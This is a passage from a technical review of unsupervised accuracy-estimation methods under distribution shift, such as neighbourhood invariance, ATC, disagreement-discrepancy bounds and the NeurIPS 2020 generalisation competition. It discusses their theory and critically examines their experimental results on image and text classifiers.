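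Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turn this idea into a general assumption, expansion. They study self-training, in which a new classifier learns from an earlier classifier's predictions on unlabelled data, known as pseudolabels. In their definition, two inputs are neighbours if their sets of transformed copies overlap. Pᵢ is the distribution of the inputs in class i, and N(V) is the set of all neighbours of the inputs in a set V. Class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

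Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min(c · Pᵢ(V), 1)

For example, if a = 1/2 and c = 1.5, any set containing 40% of a class's inputs must have a neighbourhood containing at least 60% of the class's inputs. The unconnected clusters violate this condition because A contains half of the cats and its neighbourhood is A itself.

Suppose a classifier gives every copy of an input the same prediction. Two neighbours share a possible copy, so they must have the same predicted class. If the classifier split the cats into two groups with different labels, one group would contain at most half of them. By expansion, that group would have neighbours in the other group, which contradicts the fact that neighbours have the same predicted class. The classifier must therefore give the whole class one label.

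Real classes are not perfectly separate, so Wei and colleagues also assume that the true class changes among the allowed copies for at most a small share s of inputs. They take c to be greater than 1 and consider the most stable classifier among those that predict every class often enough. Its error is at most max(c/(c − 1), 2) · s under the best matching of predicted classes to true ones. With c = 1.5 and s = 1%, this limit is 3%. The matching is necessary because no one can tell from unlabelled data which predicted class is, for example, cats.

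Information from outside NI can identify each cluster's class. In the four-cluster example, one label from each cluster would be enough to determine the accuracy, even without connections. Knowing that half of the animals are cats would not be enough, because six assignments of classes to clusters would remain possible, with accuracies of 0%, 50% or 100%. Source accuracy is enough if the connections run between source and target data. For example, if A and C also occur in the source data and the classifier is right on both, it must be right on B and D too, provided that it is perfectly invariant and the connections hold.

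Wei and colleagues use a weaker kind of outside information, namely that the pseudolabels are wrong for less than a third of each class. In exchange they require c > 3, though only for sets no larger than the largest error share in any class. Their result limits the error of any classifier in terms of its stability and its disagreement with the pseudolabels. Applied to the classifier that produced the pseudolabels, which has no disagreement with itself, the inequality becomes

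target error ≤ c/(c − 1) · R

where R is the share of target inputs with at least one allowed copy that changes the prediction, and c may not exceed one divided by the largest error share in any class. If the classifier is wrong on at most a quarter of each class and c = 4, for example, an R of 6% limits its error to 8%. The reason is that a small set of mistakes has many correctly classified neighbours. The prediction has to change somewhere between the two, so some of these inputs must be unstable.

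NI lacks this guarantee by itself, but the guarantee is hard to use. The user must already know that the classifier gets most of each class right on the target data. R counts an input as unstable after a single change, whereas NI averages over copies. An NI of 0.99 with 11 copies per input could mean that 11% of the inputs have one deviating copy, and drawing more copies could reveal further changes.

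The user also can't measure c, which depends on the full distribution of inputs. Wei and colleagues therefore examined images from BigGAN, an image-generating network whose whole output they could search. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours much closer than any in a set of 100,000 generated images. This supports expansion for BigGAN's images but doesn't provide a value of c for photographs from a new hospital.

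Stronger transformations connect more inputs and raise c, but they also change the true class more often. This trade-off may explain the rise and fall in correlation described above for SSMBA. Some groups remain unconnected under any ordinary transformation. No crop or rotation turns a photo of a blond woman into one of a blond man, so a classifier can be stable on both groups but right only on the women. If the target data contain only blond men, the class may be well connected, but a classifier that gets most of them wrong violates the condition on its error.

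### Invariance as low complexity

Ng and colleagues justify NI differently, arguing that an invariant classifier can ignore the directions in which the transformations move an input, and so represents inputs with fewer dimensions. A function of fewer dimensions is less complex, and less complex functions should generalise better. They therefore presented the 2022 version as a "complexity measure".

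A function that ignores rotation has less to learn than one that must treat each angle separately. But complexity arguments usually limit the gap between a classifier's training error and its error on new data from the same distribution. A constant classifier has almost no gap because it is equally bad on both. Low complexity is therefore evidence of accuracy only when training error is also low. Ng and colleagues partly account for this by stopping the training of their own models at a set loss, usually near 99% training accuracy, and discarding those that did not reach it.

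The argument also doesn't cover the shift from source to target data. A classifier that recognises blondness by long hair may be simple and invariant to rotation, but it will still fail on short-haired blond people in the target data. The low-dimension argument therefore gives a reason to expect NI to correlate with accuracy among well-trained models, but doesn't prove that it does. Bounds based on the sharpness of the loss surface, which a later section describes, don't cover the shift either.

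Classical theory covers the shift with an additional term:

target error ≤ source error + divergence + λ

The divergence depends on how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs. λ is the smallest combined source and target error that a single model of the chosen type can achieve. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this theory on about 12,000 image classifiers and found that it had limited power to predict which ones would do well on new domains. Networks could classify target images well even when their internal features made source and target easy to tell apart. For example, a network's features can separate drawings from photographs and still let it recognise a dog in either.

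### Bounds from a worst-case critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, limit the error of one particular classifier instead of every classifier of a given type. The disagreement discrepancy (Dis²) between two classifiers is

Δ(h, h′) = (share of target inputs on which they disagree) − (share of source inputs on which they disagree)

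If h′ is the true labelling function y*, disagreement with it is simply error. It follows that

target error of h = source error of h + Δ(h, y*)

Nobody knows y* on the target data, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a substitute, the critic. They train it to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with h on target inputs as much as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of y*, it can take the place of y* in the equation and give an upper limit. With n_S source examples and n_T target examples, the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

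target error ≤ measured source error + measured Δ(h, critic) + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T)]

Suppose a classifier has a source error of 10%. The critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs, so Δ is 28 points. With 10,000 examples of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 3.4 points. The target error is at most 41.4%, so accuracy is at least 58.6%. The limit is much looser for small samples. Some shifts in the experiments had only 68 target examples, which puts the last term above 18 points.

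The critic has to be a simple function, because a sufficiently flexible one could agree with h on every source input and disagree on every target input, making the resulting limit useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear functions of the network's features, which are the values it computes just before its output layer, or of its logits, the class scores before the softmax. They reason that nobody chose the true labels to make h fail, so some simple critic should be at least as unfavourable to h as the true labels are. In the four-cluster example, a linear critic that must agree with h on A can disagree on B only if a straight boundary in feature space separates the two.

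The impossibility result still applies to this assumption. Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a user cannot verify it without target labels. It does make one type of failure predictable, in which the bound is too optimistic after domain-adversarial training. This training deliberately produces features from which source and target inputs are hard to tell apart. Any critic with a large discrepancy could tell them apart, so the training suppresses such critics even if the classifier's true error is high.

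When source and target inputs overlap, Dis² trains the critic to agree with h on source examples and disagree with it on very similar target examples. The critic then disagrees more than necessary, which loosens the bound. To address this, *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) introduces overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy, which trains another classifier to tell source from target and multiplies each target example's disagreement loss by the estimated probability that it comes from the target. Target examples that look like source data therefore contribute little to the loss.

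ODD assumes that the critic's discrepancy outside the overlap is at least as large as that of the true labels, and that the classifier's target error inside the overlap is no larger than its source error. Both methods also assume that source and target share one true labelling function, so concept shift can invalidate them. Mishra and Liu derive a more general bound that adds λ for this case, but computing λ requires target labels.

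They compared the two methods with confidence-based estimators on ten image datasets and one dataset of online comments. Coverage is the share of cases in which the predicted accuracy did not exceed the true accuracy. Both bounds used δ = 0.01, so their coverage should be at least 99%.

| Method | Average error, ordinary features | Coverage, ordinary features | Average error, domain-adversarial features | Coverage, domain-adversarial features |
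|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC (negative entropy) | 6.6 points | 28.6% | 8.3 points | 20.0% |
| COT | 7.0 points | 25.3% | 8.1 points | 18.3% |
| Dis², critic on features | 28.4 points | 100% | 18.9 points | 100% |
| Dis², critic on logits | 15.3 points | 98.9% | 8.8 points | 75.0% |
| ODD, critic on features | 25.4 points | 98.9% | 16.6 points | 93.3% |
| ODD, critic on logits | 11.9 points | 93.4% | 7.4 points | 73.3% |

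ATC and COT were closer to the true accuracy on ordinary features but overestimated it in more than 70% of cases. Dis² on logits almost reached its intended coverage there, but its average error was about twice as large. ODD reduced that error by 3.4 points, but its bound failed in 6.6% of cases instead of the permitted 1%. Where only ODD's bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by only 2.5 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overestimates the overlap, which would make the critic too weak.

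With domain-adversarial features, both logit-based bounds failed in about a quarter of cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had expected from the theory. Using the full features raised coverage but made the bounds much looser. On ordinary features, dropping the sampling term reduced the average error of ODD on logits to 9.4 points, but coverage fell to 49.5%, so the result was an estimate rather than a bound.

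Both methods need source data and the classifier's logits or features, so, unlike NI, they do not work with a black box that returns only class names.

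## The main experiment on 4,644 models

Theory does not establish whether NI tracks accuracy in the networks people train in practice, so Ng and colleagues measured both in a large pool of image and text classifiers. They began with a toy problem in which they could set the distance between source and target data exactly.

### A toy test on a hypersphere

The toy problem is to tell whether a point lies inside or outside a sphere of radius 1 in 16-dimensional space. The source data are 1,000 points drawn from a normal distribution centred on the sphere's north pole, with a variance of 0.005. Each target set is a similar sample centred on another point on the sphere. The distance between source and target is the angle between their centres, which ranges from 0 to π.

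Ng and colleagues trained 200 small networks, each with one hidden layer of 16 units. To make the networks differ in accuracy, they corrupted a random share of each network's training labels, between 0 and 30%. They picked 40 distances, created five target sets at each, and computed Kendall's τ between NI and accuracy across the 200 networks. They made altered copies of a point by moving it at most 0.01 while keeping its distance from the centre of the sphere. This preserves the label because the point never crosses the surface.

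τ was high for the nearest target sets. It fell to almost zero at a distance of about π/4 and became negative beyond that. ATC behaved almost identically.

A likely reason is that the networks learned the surface only around the north pole, where it is almost flat. If a network puts a flat boundary there, with "outside" above it, every point of a distant cloud lies below the boundary, so the network classifies them all as "inside". These predictions are perfectly stable but mostly wrong, because about 71% of the points in each cloud lie outside the sphere if the variance is the same in all 16 directions. A network with a more irregular boundary may classify some of the points as "outside", which lowers its NI but raises its accuracy.

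The transformations in this simplified experiment were perfect, so distance alone caused the failure. But there is no known way to measure the distance between book reviews and toy reviews in radians, so users can't judge from this experiment whether a real shift is too large.

### The model pool

The main experiment covers three tasks. In sentiment analysis, networks predict the star rating of an Amazon review, from 1 to 5. The domains are ten product categories, such as books, clothing and toys. In natural language inference, networks label pairs of sentences from MNLI, a collection with ten genres of written and spoken English. Five genres have training data, and all ten serve as test sets.

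The third task, image classification, has three parts. Networks trained on ImageNet are tested on seven shifted datasets, including sketches, video frames and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen to make ImageNet models fail. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 or the similar CINIC-10 are tested on other collections of small images with the same ten classes. Networks trained on SVHN's house numbers are tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST and a coloured version of them.

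| Networks | Source data | Number | Settings varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Amazon reviews | 2,418 | batch size, depth, width, dropout, weight decay |
| Convolutional | MNLI | 796 | batch size, depth, width, dropout, label noise |
| RoBERTa | Amazon reviews | 332 | batch size, dropout, weight decay, label noise |
| RoBERTa | MNLI | 213 | batch size, dropout, weight decay, label noise |
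| Many architectures | ImageNet | 401 | none; existing networks |
| NiN, VGG and ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 302 | differs by architecture; includes learning rate, random seed and augmentation for ResNets |
| Convolutional | CINIC-10 | 128 | batch size, depth, width, weight decay, learning rate, batch normalisation |
| NiN | SVHN | 54 | batch size, depth, dropout, weight decay |

Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay keeps a network's weights small. RoBERTa is a language model already trained on a large body of text before any training on reviews, whereas the convolutional text networks start from random weights. NiN, VGG and ResNet are convolutional architectures for images.

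The pool is less varied than might be expected from its size. Text classifiers make up 81% of it, and more than half of the networks are convolutional ones trained on Amazon reviews. The number of ImageNet networks is uncertain because the overview gives 401, but the appendix lists 196 and a later breakdown by training method also adds up to 196.

Ng and colleagues report 112,118 evaluations over more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. This total includes 39,800 evaluations for the 796 convolutional MNLI networks, or 50 per network, although there are only ten test genres. Counting every network in the overview once per test set gives about 42,000 evaluations.

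### Label noise

Networks trained in similar ways can have very similar accuracies, which makes it hard to test how well a score ranks them. For the RoBERTa networks and the convolutional MNLI networks, Ng and colleagues widened the range of accuracies by adding label noise. They trained some networks on the original labels and others with 20% or 40% of the labels replaced by random ones. When there are five possible star ratings, a random label is right one time in five, so replacing 40% of the labels makes 32% of all labels wrong.

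In the 2022 version, Ng and colleagues write that most of their experiments needed label noise to produce a wide enough range of accuracies. They defend it as regularisation that keeps networks from becoming overconfident, and reject the objection that it makes the training artificial. But they also write that it decreases smoothness. They trained each network to a low loss, usually at about 99% training accuracy, so a network with noisy labels had to memorise many false ones. Memorising a false label can create a region of wrong predictions around an input, which lowers both NI and accuracy.

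Ng and colleagues also excluded networks that failed to reach the required loss in time. The settings for the RoBERTa networks on Amazon reviews allow 540 combinations. If the team trained all of them, 208 were excluded for this reason.

### Results against ATC

Ng and colleagues' main ranking metric is macro τ. They compute τ only among networks that share a training domain and a test domain, then average it over all such pairs of domains. The table below compares NI with the version of ATC that uses the largest softmax value. NI uses RandAugment for images and SSMBA for text. Error is the mean absolute error in percentage points after fitting a line, which requires labels, as discussed below.

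| Target data and networks | R², NI | R², ATC | Error, NI | Error, ATC | τ, NI | τ, ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, six shifts | 0.709 | 0.622 | 11.87 | 11.97 | 0.724 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.577 | 0.159 | 31.17 | 32.85 | 0.586 | 0.190 |
| CIFAR-type sets | 0.899 | 0.640 | 3.11 | 3.65 | 0.768 | 0.544 |
| Digits | 0.764 | 0.692 | 5.33 | 6.19 | 0.642 | 0.682 |
| Amazon, convolutional | 0.662 | 0.761 | 1.93 | 2.46 | 0.677 | 0.517 |
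| Amazon, RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.869 | 1.29 | 2.26 | 0.832 | 0.722 |
| MNLI, convolutional | 0.575 | 0.576 | 2.09 | 2.52 | 0.570 | 0.568 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 0.933 | 0.769 | 1.19 | 2.10 | 0.750 | 0.581 |

If there are no ties, a score puts a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs in the right order. NI therefore orders about 86% of the pairs of ImageNet networks correctly on the six shifts, and ATC about 85%.

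ATC and NI each ranked the networks better on three of the six ImageNet shifts, a split that the average does not show. ATC did better on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the original test set (0.891 against NI's 0.816), on ImageNet-Sketch (0.708 against 0.677) and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions (0.756 against 0.646). NI did better on both sets of video frames and on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions. Its lead was largest on ImageNet-R, at 0.724 against ATC's 0.521.

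ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch contain all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the other sets contain only some. Ng and colleagues kept the ATC threshold fitted on all 1,000 classes because they assumed that a user would not know which classes occur in the target data. A user who did know could refit the threshold. NI led only on sets with fewer classes, so part of its advantage may come from keeping the original threshold.

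On ImageNet-A, NI still ranked the networks moderately well, while ATC almost failed. But every method had an error of about 30 points, so even the methods that ranked networks usefully could not reliably predict a network's accuracy.

Among the image datasets, NI's advantage was clearest on the CIFAR-type sets. Its τ fell only from 0.793 on source data to 0.768 on target data, whereas ATC's fell from 0.682 to 0.544. When Ng and colleagues ranked networks of different architectures together, NI's τ was 0.837 and ATC's was 0.685.

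These figures depend on using RandAugment. Average τ on the CIFAR-type sets was 0.411 with erasing and 0.371 with flip and crop. Ng and colleagues attribute the weak results to altered copies of images that no longer show the object. This cannot be the whole explanation, because on the same test images erasing ranked ResNets well (an average τ of 0.72) and VGG networks slightly worse than chance (−0.19). A user could not tell from the images alone whether erasing would rank a set of models well.

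On the digits, τ was −0.316 for flip and crop and −0.135 for erasing. A user who picked the network with the highest flip-and-crop score would have tended to pick a bad one, which the R² of 0.208 for flip and crop does not show. Shifting the image slightly gave a τ of 0.667, better than RandAugment but just below ATC.

### Text classifiers

On Amazon reviews, NI ranked networks of both types more accurately than ATC did, although ATC had the higher R² for convolutional networks. The choice of transformation mattered less than for images, and even random replacement gave a τ of 0.821 for RoBERTa networks. Ng and colleagues suggest that damaging a few words seldom removes all the information about a review's rating.

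On MNLI, NI and ATC tied for convolutional networks, and NI was clearly ahead for RoBERTa networks. For RoBERTa, Ng and colleagues report a τ of 0.750 with SSMBA and 0.789 with EDA. The appendix values for individual pairs of genres average only 0.60 for EDA, but their average for SSMBA matches the reported figure, so the SSMBA result is safer to use.

NI did worse than ATC when one ranking included both convolutional and RoBERTa text networks:

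- On Amazon reviews, SSMBA reached a τ of 0.588 and ATC 0.663.
- On MNLI, SSMBA reached 0.301, EDA 0.572 and ATC 0.636.

On MNLI, a user choosing between two networks from this mixed pool would pick the better one about 65% of the time with SSMBA, compared with 82% with ATC. SSMBA rebuilds sentences with a RoBERTa model, so RoBERTa classifiers might be more stable on its copies for reasons unrelated to accuracy. However, SSMBA ranked a mixed pool best of the four transformations on Amazon reviews, which this explanation would not predict.

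In the 2022 version, Ng and colleagues instead concluded that NI was better than ATC on the mixed MNLI ranking, where they reported a τ of 0.445 for ATC. The NI figures stayed the same in 2023, but ATC's τ rose to 0.636. It also rose for convolutional MNLI networks, from 0.433 to 0.568, which removed NI's lead. The two versions must have computed the ATC scores differently, because rescaling the scores would not change their order. The comparison with ATC on MNLI is therefore less certain than the NI results.

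### How the pool shapes the correlation

Ng and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation can arise because the settings used to create a pool affect both the score and accuracy. They tried to avoid this by varying many settings, but label noise is still an obvious candidate for a common cause.

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. There are about 33 RoBERTa networks for each Amazon category. Suppose that 11 of them have no label noise, 11 have 20% and 11 have 40%, and that more noise always means lower accuracy. Of the 528 possible pairs, 363 then consist of networks with different noise levels. A score that detected only the noise level would order these 363 pairs correctly and guess on the other 165, so its expected τ would be

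363 / 528 ≈ 0.69

The reported τ is 0.832 for NI and 0.722 for ATC. Label noise could therefore account for most, but not all, of NI's correlation in this group. Ng and colleagues instead suggest that the RoBERTa results are strong because pretraining on a large body of text makes the networks stable under changes that preserve meaning. Their results cannot separate the two explanations, because the convolutional networks for Amazon reviews had neither pretraining nor label noise. Reporting τ separately for each noise level would help distinguish them.

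Two other results suggest that label noise does not fully explain NI's τ values. NI still had a τ of 0.677 for the convolutional Amazon networks, all of which learned from clean labels. The convolutional MNLI networks did have label noise, but NI's τ for them was only 0.570, lower than the τ that a score detecting only the noise would achieve under the same assumptions.

The ImageNet networks are closer to the models a practitioner would choose between, because other researchers trained them for their own purposes. But they are easier to rank than serious candidates for a real application would be. They include AlexNet, an architecture from 2012, and a ResNet trained on one thirty-second of ImageNet, alongside large modern networks. Almost any sensible score would rank these correctly. Source accuracy might too, and a later section examines whether NI adds anything to it.

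A correlation over such a pool can show that, among networks produced in these ways, the more accurate ones tend to be more invariant, but not that invariance causes accuracy, since a third factor such as memorised labels may affect both. It is also weak evidence that invariance can identify the best of five good networks whose accuracies lie within two points of each other, because most of the pairs used to compute an average τ may be much easier to order.

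### The calibration line

NI becomes an estimate of accuracy only through a fitted line. For a network with invariance μ on the target data, the predicted accuracy is

ĝ = aμ + b

Ng and colleagues choose a and b for each pair of training domain i and target domain o. They take all the networks trained on any other domain, run them on the target data, and record each network's invariance μₖ and true accuracy gₖ. The line is the one that minimises

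Σₖ (aμₖ + b − gₖ)²

Suppose a user wants to know how accurate a network trained on book reviews is on toy reviews. The user fits the line to networks trained on the other eight categories. If one of them has an NI of 0.80 and an accuracy of 55%, and another has an NI of 0.90 and an accuracy of 61%, the line through the two has slope a = 0.6 and intercept b = 0.07. For a book-review network with an NI of 0.85, the predicted accuracy is 58%.

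The accuracies of 55% and 61% come from labelled toy reviews. A user who has those labels can measure the book-review network's accuracy directly. The errors of 1 to 2 points on text therefore do not show how accurate NI is without target labels. Ng and colleagues also do not report the error from predicting each network's accuracy as the average of the others', so it is unclear how much of the precision comes from NI and how much from the labels.

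Ranking the networks by NI, by contrast, requires no labels. Ng and colleagues use the true accuracies only afterwards, to grade the ranking. The τ values therefore measure performance on a task that a user without labels could carry out.

ATC estimates accuracy without any target labels, so its errors are hard to compare fairly with those of NI, whose scores are converted to accuracies by a line fitted using labels. In the 2022 version, Ng and colleagues used ATC's estimates directly and fitted a line only for NI. On Amazon reviews, ATC was off by 3.5 to 3.8 points and NI with SSMBA by 1.3 to 1.9. In the 2023 version, they fitted a line to ATC's estimates too, and its error fell to between 2.3 and 2.5 points. NI still led by up to about a point, but both results now depended on labels.

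The procedure cannot be applied as described to ImageNet or the digits, because it requires networks trained on other domains. All the networks in the ImageNet group were trained on ImageNet, and all those in the digits group were trained on SVHN. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains which networks or datasets were used to fit the line in these cases. The appendix gives R² for each of the seven ImageNet shifts and describes the values only as averages across models.

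The ImageNet-A figures offer a clue. For flip and crop, Ng and colleagues report an R² of 0.679 and an error of 31.84 points. The mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is about 1,014. If both figures described the same line, the variance of the true accuracies would have to be at least

1,014 / (1 − 0.679) ≈ 3,160

But numbers between 0 and 100 cannot have a variance above 2,500. The R² must therefore measure how closely the points follow their own line, while the error is measured from a different line. This second line may have been fitted to other shifted datasets with known accuracies. If so, a user could reproduce the procedure without target labels, and the errors of about 12 points on the ordinary shifts and 31 on ImageNet-A indicate its precision more realistically than the figures for text.

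### One network on several datasets

A user may also want to know which of several unlabelled datasets a given network will do best on. Ng and colleagues tested this for text by computing τ across the target domains for each network, then averaging over the networks.

| Score | Amazon, convolutional | Amazon, RoBERTa | MNLI, convolutional | MNLI, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI with SSMBA | 0.360 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.260 |
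| NI with random replacement | 0.570 | 0.150 | 0.226 | 0.440 |
| ATC | 0.539 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.239 |

Each network contributes only nine target domains, so the individual values of τ are noisy. Even so, SSMBA, which was the best transformation for ranking RoBERTa networks on Amazon reviews, showed no correlation on average here. Random replacement, the crudest method, did best of the four transformations in three of the four columns. In 2022, Ng and colleagues left this result for future work to explain.

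They suggest that how smooth the most accurate networks are differs between domains. For example, reviews of one product category may contain more sentences whose rating changes with a single word, so even a good network will be less invariant on them. This makes scores hard to compare across categories, but it doesn't affect a comparison of networks on the same reviews.

The same problem affects the calibration line. A user without labelled toy reviews might fit the line on labelled tool reviews instead. If the same NI corresponds to different accuracies in the two categories, the line will be too high or too low for every network, but it will still rank them in the same order.

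### Medical text

To test larger shifts, Ng and colleagues ran all the Amazon networks on reviews from Drugs.com and all the MNLI networks on MedNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on clinical notes. Both contain medical language absent from the training domains. Here they ranked networks from all training domains together for each architecture, which they call micro τ.

| Score | Drugs.com, convolutional | Drugs.com, RoBERTa | MedNLI, convolutional | MedNLI, RoBERTa |
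|---|---|---|---|---|
| NI with SSMBA | 0.566 | 0.816 | 0.080 | 0.463 |
| NI with EDA | 0.567 | 0.715 | 0.110 | 0.540 |
| NI with back-translation | 0.470 | 0.766 | 0.247 | 0.527 |
| NI with random replacement | 0.373 | 0.776 | 0.102 | 0.012 |
| ATC | 0.506 | 0.436 | −0.106 | 0.354 |

SSMBA ranked RoBERTa networks almost as well on Drugs.com as on Amazon reviews, where its micro τ was 0.829. ATC's micro τ fell from about 0.7 to 0.436. Ng and colleagues conclude that softmax values had become poorly calibrated on the medical reviews, a problem that counting predicted classes was meant to avoid.

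MedNLI was much harder. No score ranked the convolutional networks well, and ATC had a slightly negative correlation with their accuracy. For RoBERTa networks, SSMBA's correlation fell from 0.730 on MNLI to 0.463, and random replacement's fell from 0.647 to 0.012, though Ng and colleagues describe the drop in correlation as minor. Random replacement had ranked the same type of network well on Drugs.com. Changing a single word can reverse the answer for a sentence pair but seldom does so for a review.

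These results show that NI and ATC can fail at different points on real data, which does not contradict the toy test, where both failed together. The results also show that a transformation can work on one medical dataset and fail on another. Without labels, a user has no direct way to tell which case applies.

### Sample size and strength of the transformations

Ng and colleagues tested the method's settings on convolutional networks that rate toy reviews. They reduced the target set from 2,000 reviews to as few as 10 and recomputed the ranking. The correlation fell as the set shrank for all three transformations they tried. With few reviews, a network's average invariance depends heavily on which reviews are sampled, and this can outweigh small differences between networks.

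The number of copies per review mattered much less. One altered copy ranked the networks almost as well as 100. For a fixed number of predictions, a user therefore gains more from more inputs than from more copies of each.

The share of tokens that SSMBA corrupts mattered more, and produced the rise and fall in correlation described earlier. Ng and colleagues varied this share from 5% to 85%. At 85%, τ was still 0.416, compared with 0.683 at the standard 15%. The remaining correlation is surprising, because the language model has to reconstruct most of the review and many copies must no longer express the original rating. The correlation may partly reflect how the networks react to unusual text rather than their stability near real reviews.

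These three tests cover a single product category and one architecture. For images, the only comparable test is the one on digits described earlier.

### Training with the same transformations

Many networks are trained on altered copies of images, which teaches them to make the same prediction for each copy. Such training could raise NI without an equal gain in target accuracy, so NI would overestimate these networks' accuracy.

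Ng and colleagues checked this by splitting CIFAR-10 networks into those trained with flip and crop and those trained without. When they measured NI with flip and crop, τ was 0.608 for the first group and 0.620 for the second. When they used RandAugment instead, τ was 0.732 and 0.719.

Only a τ computed over both groups together can show whether one group as a whole gets inflated scores. The main results include such a ranking for the ResNets, the only networks in the pool for which augmentation varied. Its three flip-and-crop values average to a τ of 0.613, which lies between the values for the separate groups. If training with flip and crop had raised NI much more than accuracy, the combined τ should have been lower. Score inflation therefore does not appear to be a problem for this architecture and this transformation.

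The ImageNet networks give a less clear answer. Ng and colleagues divided them by training method and measured NI with RandAugment:

| Training method | Networks | R² | Error | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 0.684 | 12.37 | 0.763 |
| Augmentation or other measures for robustness | 74 | 0.707 | 12.23 | 0.650 |
| Pretraining or extra data | 41 | 0.799 | 11.73 | 0.707 |
| All | 196 | 0.709 | 11.87 | 0.724 |

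The ranking was worst among the networks trained with augmentation or other measures for robustness. Some of their training methods resemble RandAugment more closely than others, so a network trained on similar transformations may gain more NI than one trained to resist small adversarial changes, for example. The groups also differ in architecture and in their range of accuracies, so augmentation did not necessarily cause the lower τ.

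## Other scores based on perturbing the input

Some precursors of NI used a network's response to altered training images to predict its accuracy on new images from the same distribution. Effective invariance and the vicinal risk proxy use unlabelled target images, as NI does, but they combine the stability of the network's predictions with its softmax values, which NI does not use.

### The 2020 competition

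In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition to predict how well trained networks generalise. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set out its rules. Entrants submitted a program that received an image classifier and its labelled training set and returned a single number. It had to return larger numbers for networks with a larger generalisation gap:

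gap = error on held-out data − error on training data

The organisers trained the networks until they fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the gap nearly equalled the error on held-out images. Even among networks with the same architecture and perfect training accuracy, test accuracy could differ by up to 20 percentage points.

The held-out images came from the training distribution, and the programs were not given them. A score computed this way is the same whatever data the network is later tested on. If one network is better on sketches and another on blurred photographs, the score must rank them wrongly for one of those two kinds of image.

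The competition had eight tasks, all with convolutional networks trained on small images. Entrants could download two of the tasks. Scores on another two appeared on a public leaderboard, and scores on the last four, which were private, determined the winner.

The organisers wanted scores that reveal more than a network's training settings do. They therefore graded entries by conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, let V_μ record which has the higher score and V_g which has the larger gap. The organisers divided the networks into groups Oₖ that shared certain settings, such as learning rate and depth, and measured how much V_μ reveals about V_g within each group:

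I = Σₖ pₖ Σ p(V_g, V_μ | Oₖ) log [p(V_g, V_μ | Oₖ) / (p(V_g | Oₖ) p(V_μ | Oₖ))]

Here pₖ is the weight of group k, equal for all groups, and the inner sum runs over the possible orders. A score that detected only the learning rate would contribute nothing, because all networks in a group have the same one. This addresses the problem described above, that label noise could account for much of NI's correlation among RoBERTa networks. Ng and colleagues took some of their small image networks from the competition, but they did not hold the training settings fixed in this way when computing τ.

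Suppose both orders are equally common within a group. A score that orders 75% of the pairs correctly removes 19% of the uncertainty about which network has the larger gap, and one that orders 90% correctly removes 53%. But a score that orders only 10% correctly also removes 53%, because a user who knew it was usually wrong could reverse its orderings. Like R², conditional mutual information therefore does not show the direction of the relationship.

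### Penalties for changed predictions

The runner-up was the closest of the entries to NI. Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, altered training images and added a penalty for each altered copy:

- If the predicted class stayed the same, the penalty was the difference between the network's probabilities for that class on the original and on the copy.
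- If the predicted class changed, the penalty was a fixed number λ that depended on the alteration.

Their best submission set λ to 6 for a mirrored image, 3 for a Sobel filter, which reduces an image to its edges, 2 each for a crop and an erased patch, and 1 each for stronger colours and more brightness. The largest penalty, 12, was for mirroring and stronger colours together. If a network's probability for "cat" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 when the image is mirrored, the penalty is 0.1. If the prediction changes to "dog", the penalty is 6.

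Aithal and colleagues penalised networks heavily for failing on mirrored images. They reasoned that mirroring leaves texture intact, so a network that has learned a class well should cope with it. They set a lower penalty for failing on images altered to remove texture, because many networks rely on it. In practice, they chose the sizes of the penalties by trial and error.

The method requires training images and softmax values, but it does not use the labels directly, because its reference is the network's prediction for the original image. The competition's networks classified nearly all training images correctly, so using predictions instead of labels makes little difference on those images. On target images, the reference could easily be wrong. If a network labels an original image "dog" and ten altered copies of it "cat", this method records ten changed predictions, but NI is 10/11.

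Aithal and colleagues scored 41.8 on the public leaderboard but 10.6 on the private tasks. Ng and colleagues argue that having to set its weights by hand makes the measure brittle. The drop in score is consistent with weights overfitted to the public tasks, but the winning team's results suggest that the private tasks were also harder for scores based on augmentation.

### Blending images of the same class

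Natekar and Sharma (2020) describe the winning entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They were wary of arbitrary alterations because an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and all networks might then make nearly random predictions regardless of how well they generalise. A user would also need to know which alterations each network was trained on.

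They instead used mixup, which blends two images pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

Mixup is usually a training method and can blend images of different classes. Natekar and Sharma blended only training images with the same label, in equal parts (λ = 0.5), and counted how often the network failed to predict that label. A blend of two cat images does not look like a normal photograph, but it lies between two training images, and "cat" is still a reasonable label for it.

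Blending can also expose false labels that a network has memorised. If a training image of a dog is labelled as a cat, a network may memorise the label, but it is likely to misclassify a blend of that image with one of a real cat. The error rate on blends may then reflect the share of false labels in the training set, which affects accuracy.

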